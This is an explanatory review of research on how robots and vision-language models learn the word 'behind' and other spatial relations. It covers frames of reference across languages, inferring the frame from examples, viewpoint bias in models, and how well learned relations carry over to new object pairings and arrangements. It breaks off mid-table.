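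An object behind another can also be hidden from view. *Learning Multi-Object Symbols for Manipulation with Attentive Deep Effect Predictors* (2022) mentions an occluded object that the robot could not grasp and so could not move. But the later systems that learn relations receive every object's position, even if a camera could not see it, so they never have to predict when an object will disappear from view. They might learn more about "behind" if they had to predict the next camera image after moving the camera or pushing an obstacle aside.

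Fichtl and colleagues argue that a robot should learn only the relations that matter for its own actions, because it can check these against experience and relearn them when its abilities change. They might therefore not see the absence of "behind" as a fault. But a robot that fetches things for people also has to understand their words, and the categories it learns by predicting the effects of its actions have no names. Someone could attach the word "behind" to "blocked by the box", but that category depends on where the robot's arm is. A person sitting across the table would say that a cup is behind the box when it is on the robot's side, where the robot can reach it.

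## How does a learner find out whose "behind" is meant?

Suppose a robot has pushed a ball around a chair and can compute where the ball lies from any viewpoint in the room. A person then says that the ball is "behind" the chair. They might mean that it is on the far side of the chair from themselves, on the far side from the robot, or on the side where the chair has its back. Which one they mean depends on how the people around the robot speak, and because all three can be true at once, more pushing won't reveal it.

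### The same ball in several languages

For a ball that is nearer to the viewer than a box and slightly to the right, *Turn around to have a look?*, a comparison of languages, gives "in front and to the right of the box" as the description that fits the English convention. The ball is behind the box and to the right by the Hausa convention, and in front and to the left by the Tamil convention. A learner who hears people describe near objects as "in front" can rule out the Hausa convention, but needs an example with "left" or "right" to tell the English one from the Tamil one.

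Speakers of the same language don't always agree either. Lee, Zhang and colleagues note that Hausa speakers can also use "front" and "back" as English speakers do, although they favour this less and may find it confusing. A learner could therefore hear the same arrangement described in two contradictory ways, both of them correct.

Some languages describe where things are without using a viewpoint. In a children's book, an English speaker may say that an elephant is behind a tree because the tree partly hides it. *Spatial description in Guugu Yimithirr* (1997) reports that Guugu Yimithirr speakers treat the picture as a space with compass directions, so if the reader faces north, the elephant is north of the tree. A child who always looked at the book facing north couldn't tell from such descriptions whether the word meant "north of" or "behind". The child would need to hear the picture described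 again while facing another way.

*Semantic typology* (1998) compared speakers of several languages on nonverbal tasks and found that people tended to use the frame their language uses for the same kind of scene. This correlation doesn't show whether people learn the frame from the words or from other local habits. But children everywhere push, carry and hide things, so handling objects is unlikely to explain why communities differ.

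### Working out the frame from examples

*Automatic selection of coordinate systems for learning relative and absolute spatial concepts* (Sagara, Taguchi and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that infers the frame from a set of examples. In a simulated home, a trainer describes the robot's own position to it with sentences such as "Your place is left of the chair". Along with these words, the robot receives its own position, the trainer's position, and the position, facing direction and category of twelve pieces of furniture.

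The trainer never says which piece of furniture is the reference object or which frame applies. The robot also has to work out which word names the place, which word names the furniture, and how many place concepts the trainer is using.

The model assumes that every concept belongs to one of three coordinate systems, and that examples of the concept cluster around a typical place in that system, in a two-dimensional bell curve. If x′ is the robot's place in the concept's own coordinates, its position x on the map is

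x = x′ (fixed map coordinates)

x = o + R(f)·x′ (the object's own frame)

x = o + R(g)·x′ (the trainer's frame)

Here o is the position of the reference object, f is the direction it faces, g is the direction from it to the trainer, and R turns the coordinates to line up with that direction.

A small example shows how the model can recognise the frame. A chair at (0,0) faces east, the trainer stands two metres south of it, and the robot is one metre north of it. The trainer says "oku", a Japanese word for "behind". Later, a chair at (5,0) faces north, the trainer stands three metres west of it, and the robot is one metre east of it. The trainer says "oku" again. The table gives the robot's two positions in each coordinate system. In the object's and the trainer's frames, the first coordinate is measured along f or g, and the second to the left of it.

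| Coordinate system | First "oku" | Second "oku" |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed map | (0, 1) | (6, 0) |
| Chair's own frame | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Trainer's frame | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The two examples fall in the same place only in the trainer's frame, one metre from the chair on the side away from the trainer. A narrow bell curve around that point makes both examples probable. The other frames need a wide curve, which makes each example less probable. The difference grows with more examples.

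The words in a sentence are further evidence. In the model, a sentence about a relative place contains one word for the place and one for the reference object, whereas a sentence about a fixed place, such as the kitchen, has no word for a reference object. If the robot is often near a chair when it hears a particular word, that word probably means "chair", which helps identify the reference object in other sentences.

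These guesses depend on one another, so the model revises them together using the standard Metropolis–Hastings method. It starts with arbitrary guesses and repeatedly proposes a change, such as moving "oku" from the chair's frame to the trainer's. It keeps a change that makes the observations more probable, and occasionally keeps one that makes them less probable, which helps it escape poor solutions. Sagara and colleagues ran this for 20,000 rounds.

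The researchers taught the robot in 104 scenes that covered four fixed places, four concepts in the object's own frame and two in the trainer's frame. They then moved a chair and tested whether the robot could find the right word for its location in 20 new scenes. For comparison, they trained versions that could use only one coordinate system. Results are averages over ten runs.

| Version | Right coordinate system | Right reference object | Right word in new scenes |
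|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed map only | not applicable | not applicable | 36% |
| Object's frame only | not applicable | 56% | 23% |
| Trainer's frame only | not applicable | 93% | 20% |
| Chooses a system for each concept | 88% | 78% | 80% |
| Same, but expects relative places to lie near the reference object | 96% | 98% | 96% |

The best version's grouping of the training examples into concepts scored 0.945, where 1 is a perfect match. Choosing the coordinate system matters, because each version with only one system had to use it even for some words it did not suit.

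The accuracies come from testing only part of the problem. The robot starts with no vocabulary, so the full method would have to divide an unbroken string of syllables into words, but in this experiment the researchers supplied the correct word boundaries. They also told the robot which frame and reference object to use when they tested it on new scenes. The robot had learned which frame each word belonged to, but it did not have to decide which frame a person would want in an answer.

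The typical errors involved the two Japanese words closest to "behind". "Oku" can mean the far side from the viewer, and "ushiro" the side at an object's back. In a typical run without the expectation about distance, the model failed to learn "oku" and learned "ushiro" as a place far in front of a chair. Some chairs in the home faced each other. If two such chairs are three metres apart, a robot one metre behind one chair is also four metres in front of the other. The rule "four metres in front of a chair" therefore fits the examples as well as "one metre behind a chair", but it fails once somebody moves a chair.

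Expecting relative places to lie near the reference object makes this mistake less likely, although it still occurred in one of the runs with that expectation. Sagara and colleagues suggest teaching with other reference objects or moving the furniture. An agent that can move a chair could do this itself and then ask for the word again. In the experiment, however, the researchers controlled both the trainer and the robot with a keyboard, so the robot could not choose its examples.

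The English word "behind" is harder to learn than these Japanese words because it can mean either the side of an object farthest from the viewer or the object's own back. The model could store two concepts under one word, but a robot that heard "behind" would still have to choose between them.

### Learning the geometry when the frame is known

Lee, Yao and colleagues, whose emoji pictures tested transfer to new combinations, wanted to find out whether neural networks could learn the geometry. They removed the uncertainty about the frame by training separate networks for each one on a million examples. They randomly rotated the animal faces and other emojis, so a network learning the intrinsic frame had to notice which way the reference object faced. In the relative frame, each statement named three objects, for example that the dog is behind the cat as seen from the rabbit.

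The networks were FiLM, which uses the question to adjust the image features layer by layer, and MAC, which works in a series of steps and stores intermediate results in memory. The table shows their accuracy on ordinary test items and on object pairings withheld from training.

| Frame | Objects in picture | FiLM, ordinary | FiLM, withheld pairings | MAC, ordinary | MAC, withheld pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
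| Absolute | 5 | 99.6% | 93.3% | 99.2% | 95.8% |
| Intrinsic | 5 | 97.8% | 86.2% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| Relative | 3 | 97.8% | 74.5% | 97.8% | 97.5% |

The scores for the relative frame cover "left of" and "right of" as well as "behind" and "in front of". FiLM and MAC did equally well on ordinary items in this frame, so a test without withheld pairings would not have shown the difference between them. MAC's stepwise design may suit a question that requires finding the onlooker, then the reference object, and then the target.

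FiLM improved when it was pretrained on an easier frame, using intrinsic scenes with two objects. After then training on relative scenes, it reached about 90% on the withheld pairings. Lee, Yao and colleagues think FiLM learned about orientation from the intrinsic scenes, so it then only had to learn a different way of determining the direction.

Lee, Yao and colleagues describe inferring an unstated frame of reference as a more challenging problem. Some people tend to take the other person's perspective and others their own, and the researchers expect an agent to need questions and answers to find out which perspective a person is taking.

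### Which frame do vision-language models use?

Vision-language models learn from pictures and text, and the writers of that text often don't state which frame of reference they are using. One of Lee, Zhang and colleagues' test pictures contains a ball, a car and a woman. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of the car from the woman's viewpoint, and to the right of the car by the car's own axes. The researchers moved the ball around the reference object in steps of ten degrees and asked nine models whether each relation held.

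When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, six of the models mostly used the camera's, as English speakers tend to, and the other three showed no clear preference. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 78% of the time when asked to use the camera's viewpoint. When the question specified the woman's viewpoint or the car's, all nine models performed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues also put the questions to GPT-4o in 109 languages. They measured how far its answers were from those each convention predicts, so a lower score means a closer fit. In Tamil, the English convention scored 40.4 and the one Tamil speakers prefer scored 55.2. In Hausa, the English convention scored 41.0 and the usual Hausa one scored 53.0. The model was applying the English convention to Tamil and Hausa words. The researchers used machine translation to produce the questions, which may have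 made them less natural, but the result fits their concern that English dominates what these models learn about frames of reference.

Models from 2026 do better, but they are still much less accurate from other viewpoints than from the camera's. In *LeRF*, Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions that depend on a viewpoint. The models answered 80 to 84% correctly from the camera's position, 43 to 56% from the position of a person or object in the picture, and 46 to 53% from that of an imagined observer.

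Xiao and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to make the frame explicit. For a question that needs another viewpoint, the model predicts where the observer is in the picture and which ways are front, left and up. A program draws these directions on the picture as arrows, and the model answers using the marked picture. Accuracy rose from 47 to 54% for viewpoints in the scene and from 45 to 56% for imagined ones, but fell from 80 to 74% for the camera's viewpoint. Turning the arrows by 90 degrees lowered overall accuracy from 58 to 54%, so the model relied on them only partly.

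Robot systems have the same bias. *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) describes a robot model, RoboBrain2.5, that locates the space "to the right of the chair" from the camera's viewpoint by default. Its developers explained in the prompt how the chair's directions correspond to the camera's and told the model to convert between them, but it did not do so reliably. They then added a separate procedure for the conversion.

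Knowing where the speaker was is not enough either. Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Contextual Observer Grounding*, gave models up to 30 pictures of a simulated house and a sentence such as "While replacing the bulb, I spotted the book to the left of the bed". The models had to mark where the book should be. Adding that the bulb was in the floor lamp, which reveals where the speaker stood, changed the average error by at most 0.012 of the picture's width. GPT-5.4's error was 0.31 with or without that detail, but 0.19 when it received a picture from the speaker's viewpoint. In a small test with pictures of two real houses, no model succeeded more than half the time. The test covered only left, right, front and up, but a viewer's "behind" also requires working out where the speaker stood and which way they were looking.

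### Guessing, asking and showing

A robot could avoid having to work out which frame is meant by always assuming the same one. In *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot received requests such as "Find the plant right of the sofa", with several plants to choose from. If the reference object had a front, the researchers counted a search as successful when the robot used the object's frame rather than its own. Training a model on answers with labelled frames raised success from 57% to 78%. When a sofa faced the robot, so that left and right were reversed between the two frames, success rose from none of ten trials to all ten. When a wheelchair faced away, so that the two frames agreed, success fell from ten trials to five.

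This shows that training can make a robot adopt a chosen frame, but the speaker may intend a different one. If a person meant the plant on their own right, the robot would now go to the wrong one. People also change frames. *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026) found that people giving instructions for moving objects switched between reference points within one task, often without signalling the change.

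One remedy is for the robot to state its frame, which models rarely do unprompted. When Chen and colleagues asked five models about spatial relations without mentioning a frame, the models left it out of 95 to 100% of their answers. When writing answers for training, Chen and colleagues avoided "in front of" and "behind" as too ambiguous and used phrases such as "between the observer and the woman". A robot can use such wording itself, but the people it works with will still say "behind".

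*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) calls an instruction ambiguous if it forces an agent either to guess dangerously or to ask for clarification, and it counts words that depend on the observer's viewpoint as a source of ambiguity. Asking doesn't always settle the matter at once. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) describes a misunderstanding about "right" between two players, Orange and Blue. Orange tells Blue to go right, and Blue asks whether this means Blue's own right. Blue then moves that way to show what the word would mean, and Orange adopts Blue's frame. But Blue has switched to Orange's original frame, so when Orange next says "left", Blue goes the wrong way. Orange hesitates, Blue checks again, and they agree to take each direction literally from then on.

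Blue's movement helped because Orange could see it and respond. A robot learning "behind" could likewise put a cup where it thinks the speaker means and wait for a reaction. If the chair's back is on the side away from the speaker, a cup placed there is behind the chair in both the speaker's frame and the chair's own, so the speaker's approval won't show which frame they meant. The robot would learn more by choosing a spot that is behind the chair in only one frame, and it can learn to find such spots by practicing moving around objects.

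The speaker still has to say whether the spot is right. The robot could learn a community's convention from recordings if they showed where the speakers stood and which way the objects faced. It could not learn from them which frame a particular person has just switched to, so it may have to ask.

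## Does a relation learned with some objects carry over to others?

A robot that knows which sense of "behind" people mean still has to use the word with objects it has never practised on. Suppose it has put cups and books behind chairs, and has picked up a teddy bear but never put one anywhere. If asked to put the teddy behind the chair, it can do so straight away if it has learned the relation, but not if it has learned a separate routine for each object. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' tabletop system passed this kind of test every time, but its vision software gave it a ready-made list of objects. Other researchers have tested agents that start from raw camera images and have to learn what the objects are as well as what to do with them.

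### Withholding some pairings

Researchers usually train a learner on every object and every relation but hold back some pairings of the two for the test, as Lee, Yao and colleagues did in their emoji test.

| | "Lift it" | "Put it on the tray" | "Put it on the bed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | training | training | training |
| Comb | training | training | training |
| Teddy | training | test | test |

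The agent already knows every part of a test instruction. It has lifted the teddy and put other things on the bed, so if it fails to put the teddy on the bed, the most likely cause is how it combines what it knows. With 20 objects and 5 relations, a learner that memorises pairings needs 100 entries, one for each pair. A learner that works out what each word contributes needs only 25, one for each word, and can handle pairs it hasn't seen.

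The test scenes must also contain wrong answers. If the teddy is the only small object in the room, an agent can ignore the word "teddy", and if the bed is the only place to put things, it can ignore "on the bed". *Spa-Bench* (2026), a test for real robots, uses the same design for the directions "left", "right", "front" and "behind".

*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes recombining the features of a fixed set of objects from changing the set, as when a learner trained on stacks of two blocks is given a stack of three. A learner that passes a test of the first kind may still fail the second. An object the learner has never seen is harder still, because the learner has no word for it.

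### Lifting and putting in a simulated room

An early and influential result comes from *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019). The agent in this study sees a simulated 3D room from its own position, receives an instruction in words and chooses among 26 actions, such as walking, looking up, gripping and turning a held object. One part of its neural network processes the image, another processes the instruction, and a third, which has a memory, combines them and gives a probability for each action. The network has no parts designed specifically for objects or relations. The agent learns by reinforcement, with a reward for doing the right thing to the right object.

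In the lifting experiment, the agent learned to find every object in a set, which meant going within two metres of it and looking at it for five steps. It also learned to lift about 30 of them, mostly household things such as mugs, combs and scissors. Lifting meant raising the object above half a metre for two seconds. The researchers then asked the agent to lift 12 objects it had only found before, including a bus, a helicopter and a rocket, and it succeeded almost every time.

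Putting is closer to a spatial relation. The room contained a bed, a tray and three smaller objects, and each instruction named one small object and either the bed or the tray as its destination. The agent practised lifting all three small objects but putting only some of them on the bed or the tray. When the researchers asked it to put the others there, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Choosing an object and a destination at random would succeed one time in six.

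The simulation made this easier than it would be for a real robot. Hill and colleagues point out that control in this environment is far simpler. An object's shape hardly affected how to pick it up, a white box marked any object within reach, and a vertical line below a held object showed where it would land.

The agent faced new target objects but never a new reference object, since the bed and the tray appeared throughout training. "On" was also the only relation it had to produce. It could therefore have treated "on the bed" as the name of a destination, much as the robot NICO could treat "left" as the name of a place. In a stricter test, the agent would have to put the teddy on a table that had never been a destination, and sometimes under the bed. *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020) describes training that is closer to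 this, in which a program randomly chooses both objects and the relation for each instruction.

### Learning "not" from 6, 40 or 100 objects

Like "behind", the word "not" doesn't describe an object's appearance. Hill and colleagues placed two objects in the room and gave the agent instructions such as "find a box" or "find not a box", which meant finding the other object. The agent learned the positive instruction for every object but the negative one for only some. They tested it on negative instructions about eight objects that had never followed "not" in training. Guessing between the two objects would score 0.50.

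| Objects used with "not" in training | Score in training | Score with new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

After training with six objects, the agent did worse than guessing because it tended to go to the object that the instruction ruled out. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other training objects. That would not help with "not a teddy" if the teddy never followed "not" in training. With 100 objects, the agent would need a hundred lists of 99 items each, so a general rule is plausibly easier to learn. The agent still got about one in five new cases wrong.

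### Seeing the room from the agent's own position

Hill and colleagues also repeated the putting task with ten objects in three environments. The agent practised putting three of the objects on the bed and only lifted the other seven. It was then tested on putting those seven on the bed.

| Environment | Score in training | Score with the seven objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 9 by 9 squares, whole room seen from above | 0.99 | 0.40 |
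| Same grid, view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 3D room, seen from the agent's position | 0.99 | 0.63 |

The score of 0.63 is far below the 90% that the agent reached in a very similar 3D room. The main difference is that it had practised putting with only three objects instead of nearly twenty. This again suggests that the number of training objects matters, although the set of lifted objects also shrank.

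The grid results isolate the effect of the viewpoint. Suppose the agent, carrying an object, has to walk to the bed. In the view from above, the agent can be on any of 81 squares and the bed on any of the other 80, which gives 6,480 different pictures of the same task. In a view that keeps the agent at the centre, only the bed's distance and direction matter, and there are just 288 combinations of these. A bed two squares up looks the same anywhere in the room, so what the agent learns in one corner also applies in the others.

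The agent-centred view showed only the 5 by 5 squares around the agent, so the improvement might have come from having to remember what was out of sight. To check this, the researchers enlarged the moving view until it always covered the whole room. The score was 0.64, which supports their explanation that the improvement comes from keeping the agent in a constant place in the picture. In the fixed view, they also made the agent visible behind the object it carried, in case it was losing track of itself, but the score stayed at 0.38. Each condition had only five agents, and their scores varied widely, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

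A view centred on the agent gives each object's position relative to the agent, which is all the agent needs for "go to the bed". To judge whether a ball is behind a chair, the agent must still subtract the chair's position from the ball's. This view may therefore help less with "behind" than with walking to a destination.

Richer experience may also help, since an agent in a 3D room sees each object from many angles and distances. Hill and colleagues found that a moving agent recombined colours and shapes better than a classifier trained on still images. Instructions in words seem to matter less, since agents that had to discover from rewards alone which kind of object to collect still did much better than chance on new combinations of colour and shape.

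### "Behind" among eight prepositions

None of these experiments included "behind". Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025), in *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments*, applied the withheld-pairings test to an agent that learned "behind" and "in front of" along with "above", "below", "beside", "on", "between" and "among". The agent moves through a simulated room that contains four arrangements of coloured shapes. An instruction such as "green cube above blue cylinder" describes one of them, and the agent earns a reward for walking to it. The wrong arrangements may include one with the same objects in a different relation and one with different objects in the same relation, so the agent has to attend to every word.

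The researchers kept certain pairings of shape and preposition out of training. For example, no training instruction asked for a capsule or a prism behind something, or for a cylinder in front of something. The agent trained on 4,800 instructions and was tested on 1,200 new ones.

Agents that started with all eight prepositions failed to learn them within 3.5 million attempts and scored 25% on the new instructions, the same as guessing. Agents that began with two or four easier prepositions and then added the rest reached 80% in training and about 76% on the new instructions. Lin and colleagues then gave one of these agents another 100,000 attempts at longer instructions with quantity words, such as "a red cube above many black cubes", and it reached 53%.

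This is direct evidence that an agent can learn several prepositions by trial and error and carry them over to new shapes. It is weaker evidence for "behind", because the 76% is an average over all eight words. "Behind" accounts for two of the ten withheld pairings. If all ten came up equally often, an agent that only guessed on "behind" could still average 76% by getting 89% of the others right. The room's layout also never changed, so the agent could have learned "behind" as a direction fixed to the room. The agent only had to walk to an existing arrangement, not put one object behind another.

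### Five colours and eight actions

In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action*, Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues (2024) at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology varied the number of possible pairings and the share they held back from training. A real robot arm handled five-centimetre cubes in five colours. It could grasp a cube, move it left, right, to the front or to the back, or stack it on a green, blue or yellow cube. Five colours and eight actions make 40 sentences, such as "move red left". A program steered the arm through each task ten times from different starting positions, while the researchers recorded camera images and joint angles.

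The network learns to predict the images, joint angles and words in each recording. It represents each sentence as a code of ten numbers and, like the model trained with NICO, learns to bring this code close to the code for the matching movement. Given a new sentence, it searches for an internal state that would produce that sentence, then predicts the matching images and joint angles.

The researchers tested the network on known sentences with cubes in new positions and on sentences it had never encountered. The error in the table measures how far the predicted images and joint angles were from a correct recording.

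| Possible sentences | New positions, about 80% of sentences trained | New sentences, about 80% trained | New sentences, about 60% trained | New sentences, about 40% trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (5 colours, 8 actions) | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| 30 (5 colours, 6 actions) | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.089 |
| 15 (5 colours, 3 actions) | 0.035 | 0.062 | 0.079 | 0.107 |
| 9 (3 colours, 3 actions) | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.090 | 0.123 |

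For the set of nine, the shares of trained sentences were 7, 6 and 3 out of 9. The error for new positions hardly changes from row to row. The error for new sentences nearly doubles from the largest set to the smallest, even though the share of trained sentences is about the same. With the largest set and the highest share, the error for new sentences was almost as low as for familiar ones.

A comparison within the table suggests that errors are lower when the network learns each action with more colours. The network trained on 12 sentences both at 80% of the set of 15 and at 40% of the set of 30, but the error was 0.062 with the smaller set and 0.089 with the larger one. Each action occurred with an average of four colours in the first case and only two in the second. In OIST's *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand*, Vijayaraghavan explains the finding by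 saying that a toddler learns "red" faster from handling many red things in different ways than from pushing one red truck repeatedly.

The sentence codes show how the network could handle a pairing it had never met. In the larger sets, the codes for the eight actions formed much the same pattern for every colour. If the patterns matched exactly, the network could find a missing code by arithmetic:

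code("move green left") = code("grasp green") + code("move red left") − code("grasp red")

The last two terms give the step from grasping to moving left, and adding it to "grasp green" gives the new sentence. In the smaller sets, the patterns differed from colour to colour, so a step learned with red cubes would give the wrong result for green ones.

The network's visual attention mechanism and two image memories also helped. While a cube is moving, one memory holds the cube and the other holds the rest of the scene. When Vijayaraghavan and colleagues removed the attention and the memories, the error in the predicted images for new sentences rose from 0.025 to 0.096. Separating objects from their surroundings therefore seems to make recombination easier.

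The experiment used real recordings, but the researchers evaluated only the network's predicted sequences and never had the arm carry them out. The images were 64 by 64 pixels, so a one-pixel error could put the gripper several centimetres off, enough to miss a cube. Computing one plan took several minutes.

The error scores also make failures look smaller than they are. When the network failed, it usually predicted a smooth movement of the wrong cube or the wrong action on the right cube, which differs little from the correct recording on average. In a separate test, the network had to name the sentence that matched a recorded movement. After training on about 80% of the sentences, it was right about new sentences 71% of the time in the largest set and 59% in the smallest. For new positions, its accuracy stayed at 70 to 73%.

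Every sentence came with ten recordings, so a larger set also brought more data. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of more examples.

### Robots that practise out of curiosity

The group's next study removed much of that uncertainty. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) let simulated robots learn by trial and error instead of from recorded movements. Each robot has two wheels, an arm, a camera and touch sensors. The instructions combine six verbs ("watch", "be near", "touch the top", "push forward", "push left" and "push right") with six colours and five shapes, making 180 sentences. The robots trained on 60 of these and were tested on the other 120.

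A robot learns to choose actions that raise the total, over time, of

r + ηD + αH

where r is the reward for doing what the sentence says. D is the curiosity reward, which measures how much the latest observation changed the robot's internal estimate of its situation, and H measures how varied its movements are. The weights η and α set how much curiosity and variety count. A robot that already knows what will happen when it pushes a cone gains little curiosity reward from pushing it again. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* describes robots that knocked objects over halfway through training, although no task required it.

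After 60,000 practice trials, robots trained with a curiosity reward succeeded on 85% of the sentences they had never trained on, compared with 41% for robots trained without it. The robots without the reward reached 81% after twice as many trials, so curiosity made learning faster, but the robots could learn to recombine words without it.

Both groups chose their own movements, so the comparison doesn't show what a robot would learn from a recording. A second voice also told each robot what it had just achieved, even when that wasn't what the instruction asked for. If this voice sometimes described actions from the 120 test sentences, the robots had already heard those sentences as descriptions, though not as commands.

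The researchers then cut the vocabulary to four verbs, four colours and three shapes, and again trained the robots on a third of the sentences. Success on new sentences fell from 85% to 29%, although the robots did equally well on the sentences they had trained on. Every robot had the same 60,000 trials, so those with the small vocabulary practised each of their 16 training sentences nearly four times as often as the others practised theirs. Variety therefore mattered, not just the amount of experience.

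Another experiment suggests that the robots learned something more general than a list of separate instructions. The researchers swapped the meanings of two instructions, so that "watch magenta pillar" earned a reward only if the robot went near the green pole, and vice versa. In nine of ten robots, success on these two instructions rose, then fell, and later recovered. Children go through a similar phase when they start saying "goed" after saying "went". The fall makes sense if the robots had begun to apply the ordinary meaning of "watch" to every object, including the swapped pair.

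The OIST group expects that the experience a learner needs will grow with the sum of the numbers of verbs, colours and shapes, rather than their product. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 17 words but 180 sentences. The results are consistent with this idea but don't test it, because the researchers always trained on a third of the sentences, so the number of training sentences grew with the product. A direct test would enlarge the vocabulary while adding only a few training sentences per new word.

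### What kind of variety?

Studies of robots that learn from human demonstrations give similar results on a larger scale. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that adding new objects and surroundings helped more than adding demonstrations with the same ones. In *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), robots learned to throw away rubbish and fetch drinks using between 1 and 16 objects, and were then tested with 16 objects they had never handled. Each increase in the number of training objects improved performance, though by less each time. Robots trained with more objects also needed fewer demonstrations of each.

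Training with many objects is not enough if each one appears in only a few places. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), a vision-language-action model practised with every object and in all five regions, but each object appeared in only three of them. The model always reached the named object in its usual regions, but its success fell sharply when the object was in one of the other two, because it had learned to link objects with locations. Similarly, a robot that had only put cups behind chairs and books in front of them could fail when told to put a book behind a chair.

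The Okinawa studies also tested spatial relations less than their sentences suggest, because only stacking relates two objects. "Move red left" and "push left" describe a change in one object's position, and a cube that the arm moves to the back ends up farther from the robot without being behind anything. The arm's cubes also differed only in colour, which doesn't affect how to grasp or place them, so the network had to attach a new colour to a movement it already knew. Differences in shape and size are harder to handle because they can change the movement. A robot that puts a lamp behind a chair has to leave more room than it would for a cup, and it may need a different grip.

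Robots can also draw objects in relation to each other, which requires no grasping. In *BURGER*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models on recorded robot drawings, including pairs of objects in the relations "left of", "over" and "under". The models could then draw new pairs, such as a cup to the left of an apple, but produced only shapeless strokes for kinds of object missing from training. The paper supports the result for new pairs with example drawings, not a success rate. The canvas also starts blank, so a model could put the first object on the left half and the second on the right without comparing their positions. Still, the models learned from recordings, so this kind of transfer does not require trial and error.

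Some researchers have used the objects' shapes directly. Mees, Abdo and colleagues (2017), in *Metric Learning for Generalizing Spatial Relations to New Objects*, wanted a robot that had learned to place a toy in a basket to also be able to place a spoon in a cup. Their method starts from 3D models of both objects and summarises an arrangement in three histograms. Two record the angles of the lines joining points on one object's surface to points on the other's, and the third records the distances between the closest points. The method learns to measure how similar two arrangements are, using examples that people have marked as showing the same relation or different ones. Given two new objects and a few demonstrations, it searches for the position that makes their arrangement most similar to the demonstrations. Jund, Eitel and colleagues (2017), in *Optimization Beyond the Convolution*, replaced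 the hand-designed histograms with a neural network that learns its own summary from the 3D models.

The histograms of Mees and colleagues do not change when the whole scene turns around a vertical axis. This suits "inside" and "on top of", which hold from every side, but the histograms cannot capture "behind" from the viewer's position, which can change when the objects turn together. To carry "behind the box" over to new shapes, the histograms would also need to include the direction from the viewer to the box.

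## Why do learned relations fail in new arrangements?

Many robots now start with far more knowledge of objects than the agents that learned from scratch in simulated rooms. A vision-language-action model, the kind of policy that Xu and colleagues taught to draw, begins as a vision-language model trained on enormous numbers of pictures and sentences. Engineers then train it further on robot recordings to output movements. It takes in camera images, an instruction and the positions of the arm's joints, and produces a short burst of movement before taking in new images. Some models output movements as numbers in text. Others, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, use an additional network to generate continuous motion.

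These models learn to move mainly from human demonstrations. A person steers the robot by remote control while it records images and joint positions, and the model is trained to reproduce the person's movements. The model usually doesn't try actions itself and learn from the mistakes. Its failures are therefore evidence about learning from recorded actions, but only weak evidence about what a robot would learn by exploring.

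### High scores on familiar tasks

These models are very good at tasks they have practised. LIBERO is a standard set of simulated household tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. A model from *Spatial Representation Distillation and Knowledge Routing for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) succeeded in 98.5% of its attempts there, as did two rival models. On the ten LIBERO tasks meant to test spatial reasoning, it reached 99.6%. In CALVIN, another simulation, a robot receives five instructions in a row. The model completed 4.4 of the five on average in a setting absent from its training.

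*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 released vision-language-action models, without further training, in 270 new scenes built in the LIBERO simulator. The scenes cover six abilities equally, and each model attempted each scene 50 times. The spatial scenes change where objects stand, which direction the instruction names or which object it uses as the reference. The models succeeded in 22.3% of attempts on average overall, and in 13.0% on spatial reasoning, their weakest ability.

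Three of the models also appear in the LIBERO results that Park and colleagues compiled.

| Model | LIBERO, spatial tasks | *VLA-GAUGE*, spatial scenes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 16.9% |
| Evo-1 | 92.7% | 8.0% |
| NORA | 92.2% | 2.2% |

A robot can therefore score above 90% on a spatial test without learning relations that it can use elsewhere. Unusual layouts don't fully explain the drop, because the 12 models averaged only 16.0% in spatial scenes that followed the layout rules of the LIBERO training data, compared with 8.4% in scenes that broke those rules. The best model, π0.5, scored about 47% in both kinds of scene.

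One of the 12, SimpleVLA-RL, was trained with reinforcement learning. Its developers reported 99.1% on LIBERO, but it scored 8.0% in the new scenes and only 2.2% on the spatial ones. So learning by trial and error was not enough to give this model relations that transfer. But Xiao and colleagues did not compare it with an otherwise identical model trained only on demonstrations, so its score doesn't show whether reinforcement learning helped or hurt.

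### Familiar objects in a new pairing

*Spa-Bench* tests real robots on withheld pairings, so that unfamiliar objects and movements are unlikely to explain a failure.

The researchers used a small tabletop arm and 27 objects. People steered the arm through 1,200 demonstrations, 200 for each of six tasks. In four tasks, the robot must identify an object from a spatial description, such as "the upside-down cup" or "the third object from the left", and put it in a bowl. In the fifth, it must leave a given number of objects in the bowl. In the sixth, relational placement, it must put one object to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. Directions are always relative to the robot, so the frame of reference never changes.

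The table shows three of the six object pairs in the placement task. The demonstrations included directional instructions for the "trained" cells but none for the "withheld" ones.

| Direction | Green pen, red block | Green pen, pink marker | Blue block, pink marker |
|---|---|---|---|
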